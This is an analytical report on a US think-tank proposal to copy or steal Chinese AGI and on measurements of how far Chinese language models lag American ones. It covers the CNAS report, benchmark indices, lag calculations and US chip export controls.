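# Whether Western labs could copy or steal Chinese AI, and how fast China is advancing

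## The proposal to copy China's AI and what there is to copy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Companies in both the United States and China say they are working towards it, and most American policy on AGI aims to get there first and slow China down. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, also considers what to do if China gets there first. Its author, Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the centre's Indo-Pacific Security Program, makes nine recommendations to American policymakers. One is to "Prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first."

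Stokes works out the politics of a hypothetical world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting that it is coming. Some of the press coverage missed this. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote on the technology site Futurism that the report begins by assuming AGI is inevitable. The advice on theft depends on AGI being built at all and on China building it before the United States.

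### Where copying stands among the options

Stokes divides the road to AGI into four phases. In the first, both states are pursuing it; in the second, one is about to achieve it; in the third, one has it and the other does not; and in the fourth, both have it. Copying is a tool for the third phase, and its only purpose is to bring about the fourth.

He concedes that the phases might blur, because AGI may not arrive as a single event that outsiders can observe. The plan begins with "if China gets it first", so it depends on Washington knowing when that has happened. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an Italian account of the full report, reports Stokes's worry that AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, because chips, data centres, electricity, software and skilled staff all have civilian uses, and finding them would not prove that a secret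 project exists.

The same account lists what a country that has fallen behind could do, in rising order of risk: diplomacy, speeding up its own programmes, gathering intelligence, acquiring the rival's technology, cyber operations and military strikes. Copying therefore carries a middling risk. Sabotage, by agents on the ground or by hacking, is riskier, though Stokes thinks that cyberattacks of this kind "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that missile and bomb strikes would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

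Sabotage and strikes aim to set China back, whereas copying aims to help the West catch up and leaves China's system running. Stokes also doubts that bombing would achieve much, because an AGI system might run on scattered infrastructure and its owner might replicate it or move it elsewhere. He uses this as an argument against strikes, but it also helps the case for theft, because if the owner can copy and move the system, then in principle someone else can too.

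The South China Morning Post reported the proposal on 4 September under a headline about military strikes, and Stokes replied on X that analysing an option is not the same as recommending it. That seems fair for the strikes, since his list asks only for a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China. But his defence does not cover theft, because he explicitly tells the government to prepare for it.

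Two other parts of the report limit what a theft could be worth. Stokes argues that neither country would gain dominance simply by having AGI. It would have to put the system to work on valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that would fail. A perfect copy would therefore give the United States a starting position and little else. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, alongside his advice to steal from it. The two countries' leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up further talks. Stokes accepts that policymakers will have to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination, but American spies in Chinese labs would make that tension much worse.

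### Why a Chinese surprise is thinkable

The United States is ahead on the usual measures. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, reach the same level of performance as American ones months later. Stokes plans around a Chinese win because, he says, China could make a "surprise technological breakthrough" outside frontier models, in robotics and other embodied AI, which is AI that acts through a physical body.

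Some researchers think robots that handle real objects could help developers build "world models", systems that have learned how the physical world behaves well enough to predict what an action will do. On this view, robots can learn things from handling objects that text can't teach. *China's Embodied AI*, published in December 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that this idea has official support in China, which is backing robots and drones both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI, while the United States favors large models.

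How hard China is trying to build AGI is less clear. Stokes himself calls its approach a "messy and still-developing mix" and says that AGI is not the guiding star for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, went further, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology that will speed up many industries. China could still arrive at AGI by accident while building better factory robots, but the claim that robots lead to general intelligence remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the valuable part might be years of experience from machines working in Chinese factories, which would be harder to take than a file.

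### The case for theft, and the replies

Stokes writes that stealing China's AGI would be justified "legally and normatively" because of China's own alleged history of stealing American intellectual property. Many people in Washington make that allegation. In April 2026 the House committee that heard Chan called its hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", and another witness, Mahmood (2026), made the charge in his title, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. Andrew Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's incentives to steal American AI are mixed, partly because its leaders have reason to fear what a foreign model might contain, but he had no doubt that China is taking active steps to get the technology.

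The argument from reciprocity is weaker than it looks, even if every allegation is true. TechRadar asked whether the same logic would justify China in bombing American data centres, and one could ask the same about theft. A rule that lets victims steal back would let either side steal as soon as it could name a grievance. Whether the law supports Stokes depends on which rules of espionage one applies.

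His other remark about theft is practical and better explains the word "prepare". He writes that the US government and its intelligence agencies have "not been organised for espionage to gather technological secrets for decades". If he is right, a president who learned that China had AGI could not simply order the agencies to steal it, because they would already need to have people who know what to look for.

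Critics mostly objected to the proposed bombing. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Striking data centres over how China might or might not use them in future, he said, "would be the height of recklessness". The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) took the headline of its article *鲁莽至极* (2026) from his phrase. The article acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a government decision, but objected to the talk of espionage as well as strikes, and pointed to Stokes's admission about the agencies.

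The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, replied with *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, subtitled "A dangerous delusion". It likened talk of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It also stressed CNAS's ties to the government. Kurt Campbell, who co-founded the think tank, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and the newspaper thought such ideas might one day make their way into official policy too. It did not discuss theft. None of these critics asked whether a copy of Chinese AI would be useful, which depends on what there is to copy.

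### Training a model and running it

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and its Chinese counterparts, is a very long calculation. The computer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into numbers. It multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers to produce a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them.

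Training is the search for good weights. They start out random. The developer's computers feed in some text, look at the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and score the miss with a quantity called the loss:

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct token)

The loss is about 1.39 if the model gave the right token a 25% chance, and about 0.69 if it gave it a 50% chance. The computer uses calculus to work out which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, and repeats the cycle over trillions of tokens. Later stages train the model on worked examples and reward answers that human graders approve of or that pass automatic tests.

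Running the finished model, called inference, does not change its weights. The computer picks the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation until the answer is complete.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running a single copy of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly eight weeks on 2,048 chips, not counting earlier research and experiments. One server with eight large-memory chips can run the finished model. Copying a model is mainly attractive because whoever obtains the weights skips the training run and the work that led up to it. But a service on the scale of Doubao, the chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, which has more than 100 million users a day, would still need a great many chips to answer its users, even with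 stolen weights.

### The parts that someone could copy

Lohn sorts what China is trying to acquire into expertise, hardware and models. The same categories apply to what Western labs could take from China, though each covers several different things.

The weights are the most obvious target. V3 has 671 billion of them, in files that total around 700 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Anyone with those files and suitable chips can run the model with all its abilities, but nobody can tell from the weights why a given number has the value it has or which step in training produced a given skill.

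Some of the code defines the model's structure, some runs the training across thousands of chips, and some serves the finished model to users or lets it use tools. Code can also reveal a company's intentions. Lohn mentions leaked code from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that included a routine for poisoning rival models that try to copy its product.

Another thing to copy is the data, which includes trillions of tokens of text, images and computer code, plus the examples and graded exercises that developers write or generate for the later stages of training. Companies guard it closely. The data, code, settings and order of steps together make up the training recipe, the full account of how a developer produced a model. The recipe is more useful than the weights in one respect, because a copier with enough compute can use it to make the next model, not just obtain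 the current one.

AI companies use thousands of specialised chips, with fast memory and networks to join them, in data centres that consume as much electricity as a town. A rival might learn a chip's layout from a sample and still be unable to manufacture it. A robot has a body of motors, joints, sensors and batteries, which a competitor can buy and take apart, and a model that controls it, which is an ordinary file.

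The last thing to copy is the researchers' expertise. Much of what a good research team knows is tacit knowledge, skill that its members have gained from experience and not written down, such as which experiments failed and what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong. A rival has to hire the people or repeat the experience to get it. Lohn says the Chinese Communist Party has tempted or coerced AI researchers to move to China.

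### Open and closed models

How much a copier has to steal depends on what the developer releases. A closed model's weights stay private, and customers can use the model only through its owner's service. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, while China has both kinds. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes Doubao as a closed consumer product and says Alibaba opened its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud business, while DeepSeek opened its own to attract researchers. People have downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times.

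An American lab can therefore download Qwen or DeepSeek's models today, but companies that publish their weights usually keep the training data and much of the training code private. Today's openness is also weak evidence about the case that worries Stokes. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their models because it brings them customers and staff, but a company that had built AGI, with the Chinese state taking an interest, would have strong reasons to stop.

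His recommendation covers several different activities. Reverse engineering means studying a finished product to work out how its maker built it, and theft means taking what the maker has kept private. There are five main ways to copy an AI system.

| Route | What the copier starts from | What the copier hopes to get |
|---|---|---|
| Studying published models | Weights and technical papers that anyone can download | A working model and clues to its recipe |
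| Distillation | Answers from another model (the teacher) | A new model (the student) that imitates the teacher |
| Theft of files | A company's private storage | Weights, code, data or the whole recipe |
| Teardown | A chip or robot, taken apart | Its design, parts and cost |
| Hiring | People who did the work | Tacit knowledge |

Only taking files without permission is stealing in the ordinary sense, though a company may forbid distillation in its terms of service, and a researcher who changes jobs may take files along.

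Whether Stokes's advice is good depends on two questions. The first is whether China is ahead anywhere, because a country gains little by copying a rival that trails it. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) expected China to remain "at least a close second" to the United States in AI, with limited access to compute as a main constraint. But Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing to make other kinds of progress, and The Cipher Brief notes that China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. The second question is whether an American lab that had the weights, the code or the robot could match what its Chinese makers do with it, and how long that would take.

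## How far Chinese language models are behind American ones

Nearly every estimate of how far Chinese models lag American ones starts from benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to many AI models to compare their scores. Estimates in months measure the time between an American model reaching some level and a Chinese one reaching it, and most put the best Chinese models of spring and summer 2026 four to eight months behind. Estimates in points and percentages vary far more. In October 2026 Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, put the gap at 3%. A month later, on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

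### Putting many tests on one scale

Benchmarks wear out. Epoch AI has found that they tend to saturate within one to three years, which means that the leading models get almost every question right and the test no longer separates them. Anyone comparing models over several years has to join old, easy tests to new, hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a test:

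expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as models improve. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a fairly steep slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 should score 25% on it and a model at 150 should score 72%. Epoch's software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once, without using other information such as release dates, country of origin or spending.

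The scale is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130, and GPT-5, which OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) released in August 2025, at 150. The non-profit METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete about half the time, judged by how long the task takes a person. As a rough guide, Epoch AI noted that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points went with a doubling of the time horizon.

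In the scores Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 162.5. The best Chinese model was Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, at 157.3, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4 and the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 155.2. If the old rule of thumb still held, Kimi K3 could manage tasks about half as long as Fable 5 could.

### The government's test of DeepSeek

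The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing office within the standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). Its statistical method is similar to Epoch's but simpler, with a difficulty for each task and a capability for each model, but no slopes. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, regardless of how many benchmarks each had.

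The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rates models on a scale where every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 12. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 and was therefore about eight months behind the leading American models.

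CAISI isn't neutral. It describes part of its job as helping to secure American leadership in AI, and the White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch's figures also agree with CAISI's findings. They put V4 Pro at 149.2, just under GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier.

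### What the percentages measure

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, found a much smaller gap. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported this finding as "near parity", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead. CAISI published its eight-month estimate less than three weeks later.

Stanford's percentage comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings. A percentage difference between two ratings is meaningless because the ratings have no natural zero. At ratings of around 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, and by the usual chess formula the leader should beat the other model about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the leader would still win 56% of the time, but its lead would shrink to 1.6%. The AI Index is evidence that people asking everyday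 questions only slightly preferred the best American model, but it's a poor guide to whether a model can carry out a long piece of work.

Bloomberg Intelligence measured the American lead with LiveBench, a set of questions with checkable answers in mathematics, coding, reasoning, language and data analysis. The organisers keep replacing the questions so that developers can't train their models on the answers. By Bloomberg's estimate, the lead fell from 15% to 9%, and then to 3% by October 2026.

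The index from Artificial Analysis leans towards long practical tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in four equally weighted groups: office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one test, the model gets thousands of files from a simulated business project and has to produce finished documents. In others, it has to change the code of real software projects or do scientific work by typing commands into a computer. Part of the score depends on the model not making up an answer when it doesn't know one. In the test of automating business software, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks something it should have left alone.

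### How the gap can be 3% and 18 points

CAISI's results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro include both kinds of answer. The table lists the nine tests by the size of the gap between the two models.

| Test | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
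| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and PhD-level science | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles, not public | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |

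The gap between the two models that month depends on which tests an analyst averages. It is about 3 points across the five mathematics and science tests and 35 across the bottom three.

Epoch's formula explains most of this. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 are about 5 points apart on Epoch's scale. On ARC-AGI, which is now easy for both, the formula predicts scores of 92% for Kimi K3 and 97% for Fable 5. On a hypothetical test with the same slope but a difficulty of 160, it predicts 36% and 63%, a gap about five times as large. LiveBench's short questions resemble the ones at the top of the table, so a small gap there is unsurprising. A 3% gap on a test where both models score highly is compatible with a large gap in ability.

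Strict marking widens the differences further by turning a small gap in reliability into a big gap in score. In one Artificial Analysis test, models read long professional documents and get credit for a task only if they meet every criterion, of which there are about 13 per task. If one model meets each criterion 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, and the misses are independent, the first will pass 51% of the tasks and the second 25%. This is a reasonable way to mark, because real users often need every part of a job to be right.

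The mix of tests has also changed. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60, a gap of 6 points. The firm then rebuilt its index several times. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA-Diamond as saturated and doubled the weight on private tests to 40% of the total, to stop companies gaming the results. In October it introduced harder tests of coding, science and general knowledge. Kimi K3 scored 57 when Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested it in July and 44 on the October version, though Moonshot hadn't made the model worse. Changes to the index therefore explain part of the gap's growth from 6 points in April to 18 in November, but the published totals aren't enough to work out how much.

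Some of it is real, though. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 4 points more than its predecessor on the September index. Moonshot responded in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored about 3 points more than Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, after Bloomberg's reading.

Chinese models are also stronger at some tasks than others. When Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that it ranked first in Arena for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives ratings of 1,679 for Kimi K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5. By the formula used for chess ratings, voters should prefer Kimi K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. But Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest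 problems in FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics, while some American models solved nearly 90%.

The same thing happened in the November figures. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind Fable 5.2 overall, but on one set of ratings in Artificial Analysis's *All evaluations* it scored 1,672, while Fable 5.2, set one step below its maximum effort, scored 1,676. That difference is well within the margin of error. Kimi K3 had also come first in July on Artificial Analysis's test of automating business software.

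"Erased" was therefore too strong a word for July, and the overall rankings are still clear. But an American lab thinking of copying a Chinese model would care less about its average performance than about the few tasks it does better than any of the lab's own models. In 2026 those tasks were front-end coding and some kinds of office automation.

### From points to months

Points are hard to picture, so analysts convert them into time. The calculation for Kimi K3 needs only a few of Epoch's scores.

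The top American score rose from 142.7 on 17 December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, to 162.5 on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. This is a gain of 19.8 points in 17.7 months, or 1.12 points a month. Kimi K3 is 5.2 points below Fable 5.

5.2 points ÷ 1.12 points a month ≈ 4.6 months

This is how long the frontier would take, at its average speed, to advance from Kimi K3's level to Fable 5's. It slightly understates the lag because it leaves out the five weeks between Fable 5's release and Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July. Adding them makes the lag nearly six months.

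As a check, comparing release dates gives a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The first American model to score higher than Kimi K3 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 and came out on 5 March 2026, 4.4 months before Kimi K3. The previous American record, GPT-5.3 Codex's 156.2, is just below Kimi K3's score and dates from 5 February, 5.3 months before Kimi K3. Scores jump from one release to the next, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score.

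scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* gives three ways around this: using the nearest frontier model above, using the nearest one below, or fitting a smooth line through the frontier. scaling01 prefers the line. Epoch's line, which rises 14 points a year, passes Kimi K3's score in about the second week of February, five months before the model's release.

The simple division gives a lag of nearly six months, the line gives five, and the dates give a bit over four or a bit over five. The estimates differ because progress isn't steady. Between early February and late April 2026, the American record rose from 156.2 to 161.7, about twice the average speed, so a lag measured across those weeks is shorter than one calculated from the average.

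The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If its true score is at the bottom of that range, the first American model to score higher is GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the lag is seven months. If it is at the top, the first is GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, and the lag is under three months. For a single model, this method can't estimate the lag more precisely than about five months, give or take two.

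Epoch AI calculated that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At the frontier's long-run average of 14 points a year, however, 8 points is almost seven months. One likely reason for the difference is that the frontier was moving faster than that average in those months. The estimated lag in months therefore depends on the method used to calculate it.

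### The gap since 2023

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That analysis covered models released up to December 2025. The table uses Epoch's September 2026 scores to follow the gap further. For the best Chinese model at each of six points in time, it shows how far its score was behind that of the best American model on the day of release, and how long it had been since an American model first scored as high.

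| Chinese model | Released | Score | Best American score that day | Gap in points | First American model at that level | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 117.0 | 126.2 | 9.2 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 127.6 | 3.0 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 | o1, December 2024 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 153.1 | 6.6 | o3, April 2025 | 7 to 8 |
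| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 158.6 | 7.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model on Epoch's list matched it for more than a year. The lag in months kept growing even as the gap in points closed, because American progress was slow too. In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 was 3 points and 14 months behind the frontier.

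The lag then shrank to about a month. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, only a month after o1, the first model to score higher than R1. R1 had the same 3-point gap as DeepSeek-V2, but it scored well above OpenAI's first two reasoning models, which were then four months old. The lag therefore depends heavily on which model's release date is used for comparison. Epoch's minimum of four months and the table's one month probably both refer to R1's release.

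American companies pulled away again during 2025. Epoch's frontier rose by about 6 points a year with older kinds of model and by 14 a year with reasoning models. Between DeepSeek-R1 in January and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December, China's best score went up by less than 7 points, while the American record rose by more than 10. CAISI also noticed the slowdown. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the best Chinese model to date but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The gap was recently at its widest on 23 April 2026, three days after the release of Kimi K2.6, when GPT-5.5 Pro put the United States 10.7 points ahead.

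The lag shrank over the next three months. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max in May and Kimi K3 in July together raised the Chinese record by more than 6 points, while the American record rose by less than one. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also found a narrowing gap. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

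*How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a different history. It tracks open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index and finds that the gap was widest in December 2024, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek-V3 roughly equalled a model Anthropic had released that February. On Epoch's scale, DeepSeek-V3 was well ahead of that model and only three or four months behind the frontier. In both histories, the lag in mid-2026 was shorter than the average since 2023, but the earlier ups and downs depend on the index.

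The table shows that the gap nearly closed in January 2025 and then reopened. This doesn't support the claim by Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the firm AiEnsured, one of the experts NDTV quoted, that the gap is "collapsing exponentially" and that soon there won't be one. Frontier models also improve more in a month than they used to. At their pace before reasoning models, they would have taken more than ten months to cover the 5.2 points between Kimi K3 and Fable 5, so a lag of four or five months in 2026 means a larger difference in ability than the same lag would have in 2023.

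### Do the scores flatter Chinese models?

The most common objection is that Chinese companies tune their models to do well on well-known tests. Epoch says there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than makers of closed ones, so its index may understate the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro looks like an example. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it was level with American models about two months old. CAISI's tests, some of them private, put it eight months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it only 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index of the time.

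Private tests guard against tuning, since nobody can train on questions they haven't seen. The DeepSeek model dropped from 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, to 44% on CAISI's private PortBench. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 dropped less, from 79% to 60%. But CAISI also tested GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper American model with about the same overall ability as DeepSeek's, and its score fell from 73% to 41%. DeepSeek's larger drop therefore isn't proof of tuning. The simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and all weaker models struggle with it. DeepSeek surely chose tests that made its model look good, but CAISI's results don't show that it cheated.

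Whether a Chinese company tuned its model to the public tests or the model did best on easy ones, a buyer or thief who judged the model by those tests would expect too much of it on long, unfamiliar tasks. Training on another model's answers might have a similar effect.

Price favours China, but none of these indices includes it in its main score. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found comparable in both ability and price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and beat it in Arena's general ranking. Stokes argues that the value of an AI system depends on doing useful work more cheaply than the alternatives. If so, a model that is five months behind but much cheaper may be the better product for many customers.

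### Models that nobody outside can test

Epoch and the other index-makers date a model from its public release, but companies use their models internally first. The opening post of the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the lag at under two months, because Kimi K2.6 had scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index than the American Opus 4.6, which was released only in February. The objection was that Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in-house in February, whereas Moonshot had probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Counting Mythos would make the true gap about six months.

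The figure of a couple of weeks is a guess, but the general point is sound and also affects the Kimi K3 estimate. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, in June. If the company already had that level of ability in February, no Chinese company had publicly matched it by mid-July, at least five months later. It wouldn't be right to add Anthropic's delay before release to the public lag, because Chinese developers also take time to release finished models. The difference between the two delays is what matters. If American companies hold their best models back for longer, as Anthropic did with Mythos, public scores make China look closer than it is.

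Secrecy could also make Chinese labs look further behind than they are. If a Chinese company kept a breakthrough model private, CAISI could not download it and Epoch would have no scores for it. The measured lag of several months is therefore good evidence about the models China has released, but much weaker evidence that no Chinese lab has a better one.

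## What sets the pace of Chinese AI

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American labs with a small fraction of their computing power. Skilled researchers, efficient methods and cheap electricity help them, while money and state policy both help and hinder them. Their main constraint is a shortage of advanced chips, which the US government has been deliberately worsening since 2022.

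### American limits on chips

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the limits, because Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, had been selling China chips designed to fall just below them. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement worldwide, but that May the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the new rule. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that this left Chinese companies unable to buy the best chips but able to rent time on them in countries such as Singapore. Some chips also reached China illegally. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology there.

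Policy on direct sales changed several times. Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China* reports that Washington halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again in August, but that Beijing then discouraged companies from buying it. In December President Trump approved exports of the much stronger H200. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had come to worry that strict bans were speeding up China's own chipmaking.

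The US government licensed nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but Beijing let few of them in. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia did sell China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's family in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason.

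The day before, the Commerce Department had issued a rule to close the rental gap. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that it gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance:

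total processing performance = trillions of calculations per second × bits in each number

An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, does about 990 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, does 17,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers, or 140,000 units, so the limit is 86 Rubins. Those 86 chips would fill little more than one of Nvidia's standard racks of 72, and are far too few to train a frontier model.

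The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.AI, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But the rule was only days old when the model was due, so it can't have caused much of the delay so far. One of the sources partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation.

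Moonshot looks more exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model every six months since July 2025 and expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas capacity. One source said Chinese data centres couldn't make up the shortfall.

### One chip against another

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. In a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of the company's rotating chairmen, promised the Ascend 950DT, a chip for both training and running models, for the last quarter of 2026. The table compares his figures with those Nvidia publishes for Rubin.

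| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB a second | 19.2 TB a second | 4.8 times |
| Calculations per second, 8-bit numbers | 1 quadrillion | 17.5 quadrillion | 17.5 times |
| Calculations per second, 4-bit numbers | 2 quadrillion | 35 quadrillion | 17.5 times |

Nvidia also advertises 50 quadrillion calculations a second on 4-bit numbers, but that figure applies only when the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. So the 35 quadrillion in the table is the fair comparison.

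Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, largely determines how fast it can write an answer, because it rereads the weights it needs for every token. DeepSeek's V3 model uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. Stored at one byte each, those weights take Huawei's 950DT about 9 milliseconds to read and Nvidia's Rubin about 2. Operators spread a model across many chips, which speeds up both systems but doesn't change the ratio between them. Calculations per second matter more for processing a long prompt before the answer begins. Huawei's chip therefore trails Rubin by much less in writing answers than in raw arithmetic.

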